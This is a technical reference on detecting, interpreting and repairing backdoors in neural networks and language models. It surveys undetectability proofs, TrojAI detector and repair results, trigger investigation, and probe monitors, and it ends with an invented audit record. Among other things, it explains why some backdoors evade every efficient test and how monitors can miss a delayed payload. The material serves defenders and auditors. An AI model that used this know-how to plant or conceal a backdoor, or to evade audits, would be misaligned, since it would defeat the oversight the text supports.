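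The researchers tested nine combinations of architecture and dataset, with average attack success rates from 60.8% to 99.6%. The mean advantage of 0.12 mentioned earlier averages the results of three existing detectors: Neural Cleanse (0.14), FeatureRE (0.01) and UNICORN (0.21). Each combination had only ten backdoored models and ten references, so guessing would also produce an average above zero, because the measure ignores which group the detector flagged more often. In four of the nine combinations, Neural Cleanse flagged more references than backdoored models. UNICORN may have picked up a weak signal, since it flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 references.

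The attack also reduced clean accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues describe the losses as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The largest loss was for a ResNet-18 that reads house numbers. Its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 85.2%, while the noisy reference stayed at 94.3%. An examiner could often have told these two versions apart by measuring accuracy on labelled pictures, which none of the three detectors does. This does not contradict a theorem about ever wider layers, but it means that some of the tested models were detectable in practice. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so an accuracy test would be much less useful for them.

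### When unlimited computing power does not help

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of networks. The first layer must be a matrix of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress n inputs into m outputs. The total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is then of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.01.

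Even an unlimited search cannot reveal tampering, because it would find the same weakness in models without a backdoor. A matrix that strongly compresses its input will almost certainly have some input changes that barely affect its output. The attacker creates the matrix together with one such change and keeps the change secret. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find a change as good as the attacker's in limited time.

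The attack leaves one faint statistical trace. It removes almost all the variation in one of the n directions from each of the matrix's m rows, so the squares of the weights add up to about m(n − 1) on average instead of mn. In a demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues, the first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. At that size, the attack lowers the expected sum by 256, but the sum's standard deviation is about 634. An examiner who relied on the sum alone would be right about 58% of the time. As the layer grows, no test can improve the order of this advantage over guessing by more than a logarithmic factor.

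This backdoor is weaker than the others in this reference because it gives the attacker colliding inputs instead of chosen labels. The attacker can add the secret change to any input and get almost the same output as before. With the sign classifier, the attacker could alter every pixel of a stop sign without affecting the result, but could not make the network output "speed limit". Collisions could still cause harm in a system that compares the features of two pictures to decide whether they match.

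In a small experiment with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the secret change moved the output by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best change found by three search methods moved it by 0.03. The proof of statistical undetectability doesn't cover a backdoor this strong, although Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests might still fail to find it. The backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine networks is undetectable, but it gives the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than that backdoor does.

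The proof also requires that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much. An ordinary classifier breaks the second condition when it reduces many features to a few class scores, so the demonstration used a network that outputs features instead of classes. A typical downloaded image classifier also has a trained first layer, so the theorem does not cover it.

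### Obfuscated programs and cryptographic circuits

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same results but conceals how it works. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used a strong form of it to design undetectable backdoors for a wider class of neural networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical because the known methods are extremely inefficient. The proof of undetectability also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary networks do not, so the proof does not show that such a circuit could be added to one unnoticed.

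Draguns et al. (2024) instead built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes their aim as stopping an examiner with the full weights from finding an input that activates the backdoor. This differs from undetectability because the examiner might still notice that the weights are unusual.

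### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret rule

Kaneko proves a result in the defender's favour for attackers who use only poisoned training data. The proof assumes that the rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. In the sign classifier, that rule is whether the photograph contains a small yellow square. The attacker cannot use the rule to choose the initial weights, the random numbers or anything else in the training process.

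The proof treats the attacker's training process as a method for learning the rule:

1. The attacker trains a model on a certain number of examples, labelled according to whether each input is a trigger.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model produces the payload on most new triggers and on few other inputs. Checking whether the payload appears is therefore a fairly accurate way to apply the rule.
3. A defender who has as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training process and obtain another model that follows the rule about as accurately.

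Poisoned labels therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn. For example, an attacker can't use poisoned labels alone to install a rule that works like a digital signature, which the attacker can apply but nobody else can learn. Keeping a key secret does not help, because the model learns about the key only through the labels.

In one experiment, Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret coefficient, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both rules had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

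| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Half of the lists were triggers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models were 82% to 87% accurate on the lists they had trained on, but this did not help them classify new lists. An attacker could perhaps still use a memorised list of triggers, but the defender would need examples from that list to learn it. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

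This result does not guarantee that a backdoor can be detected, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger and an auditor with an unfamiliar file has none. For the sign classifier, these would be photographs marked according to whether they activate the backdoor, and anyone who had them would already know that it exists. Kaneko states that learning the rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

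The experiments also indicate roughly how hard it is to obtain examples. The triggers in this test required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion method to suggest inputs, then labelled them by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed. The method also had access to the exact payload, which an auditor usually does not know.

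### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who receives one input and must decide whether it activates a backdoor, rather than judge the whole model in advance. They chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that judging the whole model can be impossible.

In this game, the attacker first chooses a clean function, which gives a yes-or-no answer to each input, and a distribution of ordinary inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a second function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a small share, ε, of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger.

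The proof depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could start with a clean function that gives an odd answer on one input, then make an altered function that gives the odd answer on another input. The two functions would look alike, so the defender could only guess which was which. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so an audit is harder for the defender than this game.

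A defender with unlimited computing power can check an input by learning from the suspect model's outputs on a small random sample of inputs, then predicting its output on the input in question. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable. If the prediction differs from the model's actual output, the defender rejects the input. This works because the backdoor alters so few outputs that a small sample is unlikely to include an altered one.

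The chance of success depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of "yes" and "no" outputs. For example, the class of rules that output "yes" for every number above some cutoff and "no" for the rest has a VC dimension of 1. Moving the cutoff can produce either output for a single number, but no cutoff produces "yes" for a smaller number and "no" for a larger one.

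Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension. The defence is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Large neural networks have a huge VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of ordinary inputs.

When computing power is limited, the defence works for every efficiently learnable class of functions. It also works for some decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) in less time than it would take to learn them. But if strong program obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, a class broad enough to include ordinary programs.

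This negative result doesn't conflict with Kaneko's, because the attackers have different powers. The attacker in the game can directly write any function in the class, while an attacker who poisons labels can install only what training can learn. An auditor seldom knows which route an attacker took, so Kaneko's result is most useful when the auditor trusts whoever ran the training but not the source of the data.

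### No detector works for every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether one detector could work without any assumptions about the attacker's method. In the paper's model, the attacker replaces part of the training data with poisoned examples. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean data.

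If the number of possible data points is infinite, every such detector has a worst case in which it does no better than guessing, even if it has the training data and knows exactly what clean data looks like. This is because it must work for every kind of clean data and every sufficiently different kind of poison.

When the number of possible data points is finite, universal detection requires a minimum amount of training data. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible pictures. If clean and poisoned data can overlap even slightly, keeping the error rate to 5% in every case would require a model trained on more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ pictures, so universal detection is feasible only for very small tables of data.

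This theorem shows only that each detector misses some attack, which a different detector might catch. Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. describe attacks that defeat all efficient detectors at once. Pichler et al. also stress that detection can work in specific situations. A detector has to rely on some assumption about the attack, such as a small trigger or a known base model, and an auditor should know what that assumption is.

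### Assumptions and conclusions

| Result | What the examiner has | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers only | Secure digital signatures exist | Any classifier can have a backdoor that no efficient test detects |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Full weights and training data | One hidden layer with random, untrained first weights; lattice problems or sparse detection are hard | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
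| Choudhary and colleagues | Full weights | An image classifier that ends in fully connected layers; a noisy clean reference; sparse detection is hard | The advantage of every efficient test vanishes as the layers widen, but the change from the original file is visible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full weights and unlimited time | A frozen, random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs; limits on how later layers stretch or shrink differences | The advantage is at most of order √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors; the backdoor yields colliding inputs |
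| Kaneko | Full weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used | The rule reaches the model only through poisoned labels | The defender can relearn the rule, but may have no way to get the examples |
| Christiano and colleagues | The full model and one input to judge | A random trigger; altered answers are very rare | Defence is efficient for classes that are efficient to learn, but not for all reasonably sized circuits if strong obfuscation exists |
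| Pichler and colleagues | Trained weights and clean data | The attacker may use any sufficiently different poisoned data | No detector works for every attack, but one can work for a specific kind |

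## Interpreting a scan and deciding what to do with the model

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of comparable models that have a backdoor.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 models.

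| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models have a backdoor, so a flagged model has about a 1.8% chance of being backdoored. For a model that passes, the chance falls from 1 in 1,000 before the scan to about 1 in 9,500.

Working with odds is quicker. The scanner is 18 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one (90% ÷ 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 18, here from 1:999 to 18:999.

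Nobody knows the base rate for backdoored weights. Ali and Case's figure of about one in 2,600 is for models with malicious code, not backdoored weights. The auditor can instead try several plausible rates. If an unknown uploader's model has unexplained weight changes, the auditor might start at 1 in 20, and the same flag would then raise the chance of a backdoor to 49%.

A second check with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones, so a model that both checks flag has a 24% chance of being backdoored. A flag from a third independent check would raise this to 85%.

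A second check adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it flags 95% of the backdoored models that the first check caught, but also half of the clean models that the first check wrongly flagged. A model flagged by both then has only a 3.3% chance of being backdoored.

### Shared mistakes and ensembles

TrojAI's detectors tended to make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues describe a comparison of each team's best detector in 12 rounds. In nine of those rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams' detectors. If five detectors each flagged 10% of clean models at random, three or more would flag the same model less than 1% of the time.

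The detectors' scores were also strongly correlated, with averages between 0.68 and 0.87 across nine rounds. These figures overstate the problem, because two good detectors will agree on many models simply by being right.

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors. TrojAI's testers trained two kinds of ensemble on the detectors' results for the test models. At least one ensemble beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on those models, but in only five rounds on the holdout models, which were not used to train the ensembles. In a question-answering round, one ensemble's cross-entropy rose from 0.33 on the test models to 0.70 on the holdout models, slightly worse than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. The best single detector scored 0.40.

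Ensembles did better when they combined different teams' work. In the December 2020 image round, the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams and reached a cross-entropy of 0.15 on the holdout models. Ensembles of a single team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average. Five detectors from all three teams did almost as well as all 17.

An auditor should choose checks that rely on different evidence, such as a weight comparison and a trigger search, because two trigger searches may find the same harmless weakness.

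### Why published error rates may not apply

The calculation above assumes that the detector's published error rates hold for the suspect model, but they may not, for example because the detector is overfitted. TrojAI's testers took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. The Purdue-led team's August 2020 detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the February 2021 models. None of the December 2020 detectors did well on the February models either, although all three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers. The Purdue-led team's later detectors transferred better.

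Reese and colleagues also describe detectors that did very well on the published training models and poorly on the hidden ones. One team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. An auditor should therefore measure error rates on models that were not used to build the detector or choose its threshold.

The number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate used to train a model also significantly affected detection accuracy across the rounds that the testers analysed. Detectors tended to be less accurate on models with few classes. These patterns are tentative, because in one round the testers had about 300 models to represent some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

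A detector's verdict can also depend on the detector's own settings. Testers retrained one detector for object-detection models with 128 different learning rates and ran each version on 119 models. About 10% of the verdicts were wrong, and the errors occurred across much of the range of learning rates, so no setting was clearly safe.

One detector of backdoors in PDF-malware classifiers gave scores that varied more with its settings on models it judged inaccurately. This result comes from a single detector, but it suggests an easy check. The auditor can repeat a scan with slightly different settings and distrust a score that changes a lot.

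### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor that produces its payload only one time in ten may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly.

TrojAI's testers checked whether detectors built for reliable backdoors would also catch weaker ones. In a question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on the attacker's task. The testers then ran the detectors on models that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05, so the detectors caught weak backdoors nearly as well.

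The result was less reassuring for language models. Four teams' best detectors had perfect AUCs on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the detectors' results varied widely, with the lowest AUC close to 0.5. With so few models, the size of the drop is uncertain.

Weak backdoors also require more test inputs. If a trigger works 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 triggered inputs will activate the payload. With 50 inputs, the chance is about 0.5%.

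### Natural trojans

A classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow. This is a natural trojan, and anyone who discovers it can exploit it even though nobody planted it.

In an example from Reese and colleagues, testers trained a classifier on a public collection of satellite pictures and looked for conditions that changed its error rate. For military facilities, the rate differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. The time of day may stand in for something else, such as the region or the length of the shadows, but it works like a trigger in that it changes the model's answers.

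The clean models that many TrojAI detectors misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training, and in one round half of them were trained on the same dataset, out of 11. Many other clean models shared these features and were classified correctly, so the features aren't enough reason to dismiss a flag.

The testers optimised small patches against clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers to see how strong natural weaknesses can be. Some patches reproduced the planted triggers. None of the other small patches on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. A small patch with a success rate near 100% is therefore fairly strong evidence of a backdoor in this kind of classifier.

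### Investigating a flag

Suppose Neural Cleanse flags the sign classifier because the class "speed limit" needs an unusually small mask. The auditor first confirms that the file's digest has not changed, then repeats the search from other starting points. If the result holds, the auditor adds the reconstructed patch to 200 photographs of other signs that the search did not use. If the classifier labels 188 of them "speed limit", the patch has a success rate of 94%.

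The patch might work just by covering part of the sign. The auditor can test this by putting a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place. If the grey patch produces "speed limit" on only 4 photographs, covering the sign doesn't explain the result. The auditor should try more than one kind of control, because in TrojAI's experiments small patches of random noise almost always had success rates below 10%, but plain black ones sometimes did better.

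The auditor then needs to run the whole search, with the same limit on patch size, on clean classifiers with the same architecture and classes. Testing only the suspect model's patch on them is not enough, because each network has its own weaknesses. If the best patches for five clean classifiers work on at most 62 of 200 photographs, the suspect model's 188 is unusually high.

With a language model, the auditor should test a candidate phrase at different positions in the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports a trigger that made a Llama 2 model comply with 66% of 50 harmful requests when placed at the start, but only 18% when placed at the end. The auditor should also run the same prompts without the phrase, with an unrelated phrase of similar length, and on a clean fine-tune of the same base model.

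Khilar calls the token that a weight comparison recovers "trigger-equivalent", because training a model on one trigger may also make close variants work. A phrase that works therefore confirms the behaviour, but it may not be the exact phrase the attacker chose.

Sometimes a scan flags a model, but the auditor can't find a trigger in testing. The auditor then knows that the model is unusual but not why. If 200 tests of a candidate trigger never produce the payload, the auditor can be 95% confident that this trigger works less than about 1.5% of the time on similar inputs, but learns nothing about other triggers.

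### Deciding whether to use the model

A flagged model may be worth rejecting even if it is probably clean. Suppose a trustworthy replacement costs $5,000 and using a backdoored model would cause $1 million of damage on average. Replacing the model is worthwhile if the chance of a backdoor exceeds 0.5%. The single flag in the first example raised the chance from 0.1% to 1.8%, which is enough to justify replacing it.

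Rejecting the model is the natural choice if the auditor has reproduced a harmful payload or the sender can't explain an extra branch or a change to the weights. The auditor should keep the file and its digest as evidence, since other people may have downloaded the same model.

The best replacement is often the original developer's release, downloaded directly from the developer and checked against their digest. If the suspect model was fine-tuned, the recipient can repeat the fine-tuning on the original release with trusted data. This excludes anything the sender added, but any backdoor in the original release will remain.

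Training from scratch removes that problem too, provided the data, code and training software are trustworthy. It is realistic for a small image classifier but too expensive for most users of large language models. The new model should use the published architecture, because retraining the sender's architecture would preserve any backdoor in the graph.

### Measuring a repair

Repair tries to remove the backdoor while keeping the model's normal abilities. TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity:

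fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19 and clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.855. The repair removes (0.95 − 0.19) ÷ 0.95 = 0.80 of the attack success rate and keeps 0.855 ÷ 0.90 = 0.95 of the clean accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

A single score can hide an unacceptable result, such as the trigger in this example still working on almost one input in five. Multiplying the two shares also gives the same penalty for losing a fifth of the accuracy as for leaving a fifth of the attack working, though the second may be far more dangerous. The auditor should therefore look at each share separately. TrojAI also set the first share to 1 for clean models, which had no backdoor to remove, so including them in an average can make a repair look better than it was on the backdoored models.

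The table shows three methods from TrojAI's image-repair round.

| Method | Attack success left | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The last two methods come from SRI and use a second network that compares the classifier's internal values for a new picture with those for 300 reference pictures, then either rejects the picture or corrects the values. The methods were trained on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored. An auditor with an unfamiliar model is unlikely to have such a collection. Elsewhere in the same report, Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity as 0.94.

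Pruning damaged the clean models more than the backdoored ones. Most flagged models may be clean, so repairing every flagged model without investigating further could ruin many good ones.

Language models were much harder to repair. In the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the entry with the best fidelity, about 0.52, left an average attack success rate of 66%. The entry that cut attack success the most, to 41%, reduced the models' average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to 25%, about what guessing would score with four options per question. Detectors also performed poorly on language models. In the October 2024 round for those trained to follow instructions, every detector had an AUC below 0.6.

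### Repairing the weights

Fine-tuning on clean examples is the simplest repair, but the earlier experiments on backdoor persistence show that it is unreliable. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that neurons carrying a backdoor can settle into a state that ordinary fine-tuning does not change, especially after direct edits to the weights. This fits the earlier example of a neuron that is idle on clean inputs, since training on those inputs does little to change it.

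Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. It can fail if the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task.

Other methods change the network more drastically. SEAM, from a TrojAI team, first trains the suspect model on randomly labelled examples to erase both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. ETF-FT replaces the weights of the final layer with a fixed symmetrical pattern and fine-tunes the rest. Reese and colleagues call both methods promising but conclude that nobody can yet guarantee complete removal of a backdoor.

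DeCNIP is a recent pruning method for language models, described in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. It searches for tokens that make a harmful request look harmless inside the model, then prunes the neurons that respond to those tokens. On six open models, it cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms. A 95% relative cut would lower a success rate of 66% to 3.3%. The method changed 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

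DeCNIP's search suits backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. A backdoor that inserts a flaw into requested code may not make a harmful request look harmless, so an auditor shouldn't assume the same result for that kind of backdoor.

Lethe, from Chen and colleagues, merges the suspect model with a clean model that the user trains on less than 10% of the original training examples. It also adds harmless explanations of each prompt's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In tests on five language models and eight attacks, it cut attack success by up to 98%.

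The earlier sign-classifier calculation shows how merging with a clean model can weaken a backdoor. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 3 raised the "speed limit" score from 2 to 17, above the 9 for "stop". Suppose the clean model is identical except that this weight is 0. An even merge gives a weight of 1.5 and a score of 2 + 7.5 = 9.5, which is still above 9. If the clean model makes up 60% of the merge, the weight is 1.2 and the score is 8, so the sign is classified as "stop". The right proportion depends on the strength of the backdoor, which the user doesn't know. Merging can also activate a backdoor that someone designed to work only after a merge.

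Editing the weights that contain a visible trace is even less certain to work, since resetting them left Khilar's backdoor working. After any repair, the auditor should repeat the whole investigation, because testing only the known trigger may miss variants of it or a second backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Their method applies when the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

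Suppose the correct rule multiplies its input by a fixed number, and the user wants the answer for 7 but suspects that 7 is a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 25, and runs the model on 32 (7 + 25) and 25. If the rule multiplies by 3, the answers are 96 and 75, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The model never receives the suspicious input. Repeating this with other random numbers protects against occasional wrong answers.

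The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials and some other structured functions. No such function is known for identifying road signs in photographs, and subtracting the answers to two random pictures would not identify a sign. For ordinary classifiers and language models, the result is theoretical and does not yet provide a practical repair.

### Using a model with restrictions

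If there is no affordable replacement, or the evidence against the model is weak, the user can limit what a payload could do. An agent that summarises documents, for example, does not need permission to run commands or contact arbitrary web addresses. A person can approve payments or changes to important files, and a second model from an unrelated source can check the first one's answers.

A user who knows the trigger can filter out inputs that contain it. This takes little effort and doesn't change the weights, but it can miss variants of the trigger. The filter must also check all of the model's input, including web pages and the output of other programs.

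One TrojAI team blurred images before classifying them, since many triggers depend on fine detail. Blurring would do little against a trigger that changes the colour of the whole image. Another team's method makes small changes to each input and rejects it if the model responds unusually. This method is more accurate when the user knows what kind of trigger to expect.

A known trigger can also help to build a monitor. Reese and colleagues report on probes trained to recognise individual backdoors from a language model's activations. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.94. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.87 when the text could appear anywhere later. A monitor may therefore miss an attacker's text that appears long after the trigger.

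### The audit record

A record lets someone else repeat the audit and see what it did not cover. This is an invented record for the sign classifier.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| File | road-signs.onnx; full SHA-256 digest attached; no external weights |
| Source | Contractor's download page; no signature; no published digest |
| Comparison material | Five clean ResNet-18 classifiers with the same classes; 200 photographs for the search and 200 fresh ones; no base model |
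| Software | Exact versions of ONNX, ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and the scanners; copy of the search code, settings and random seeds |
| File and graph checks | No custom operators; all 49 nodes match a fresh export |
| Trigger search | Neural Cleanse from three starting points; threshold: anomaly index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median |
| Search result | "Speed limit" flagged in all three runs; highest index 15.3 |
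| Follow-up | Patch worked on 188 of 200 fresh photographs; grey patch on 4; best patches for the clean classifiers on at most 62 |
| Not tested | Warped and input-specific triggers; the 8-bit version planned for service; the target processor |
| Decision | Rejected; file kept as evidence; replacement to be trained from the published architecture on trusted data |

The entry for untested conditions matters most when a model passes. If the auditor had accepted this classifier, anyone planning to deploy the 8-bit version would know from this entry that it still needed a scan.
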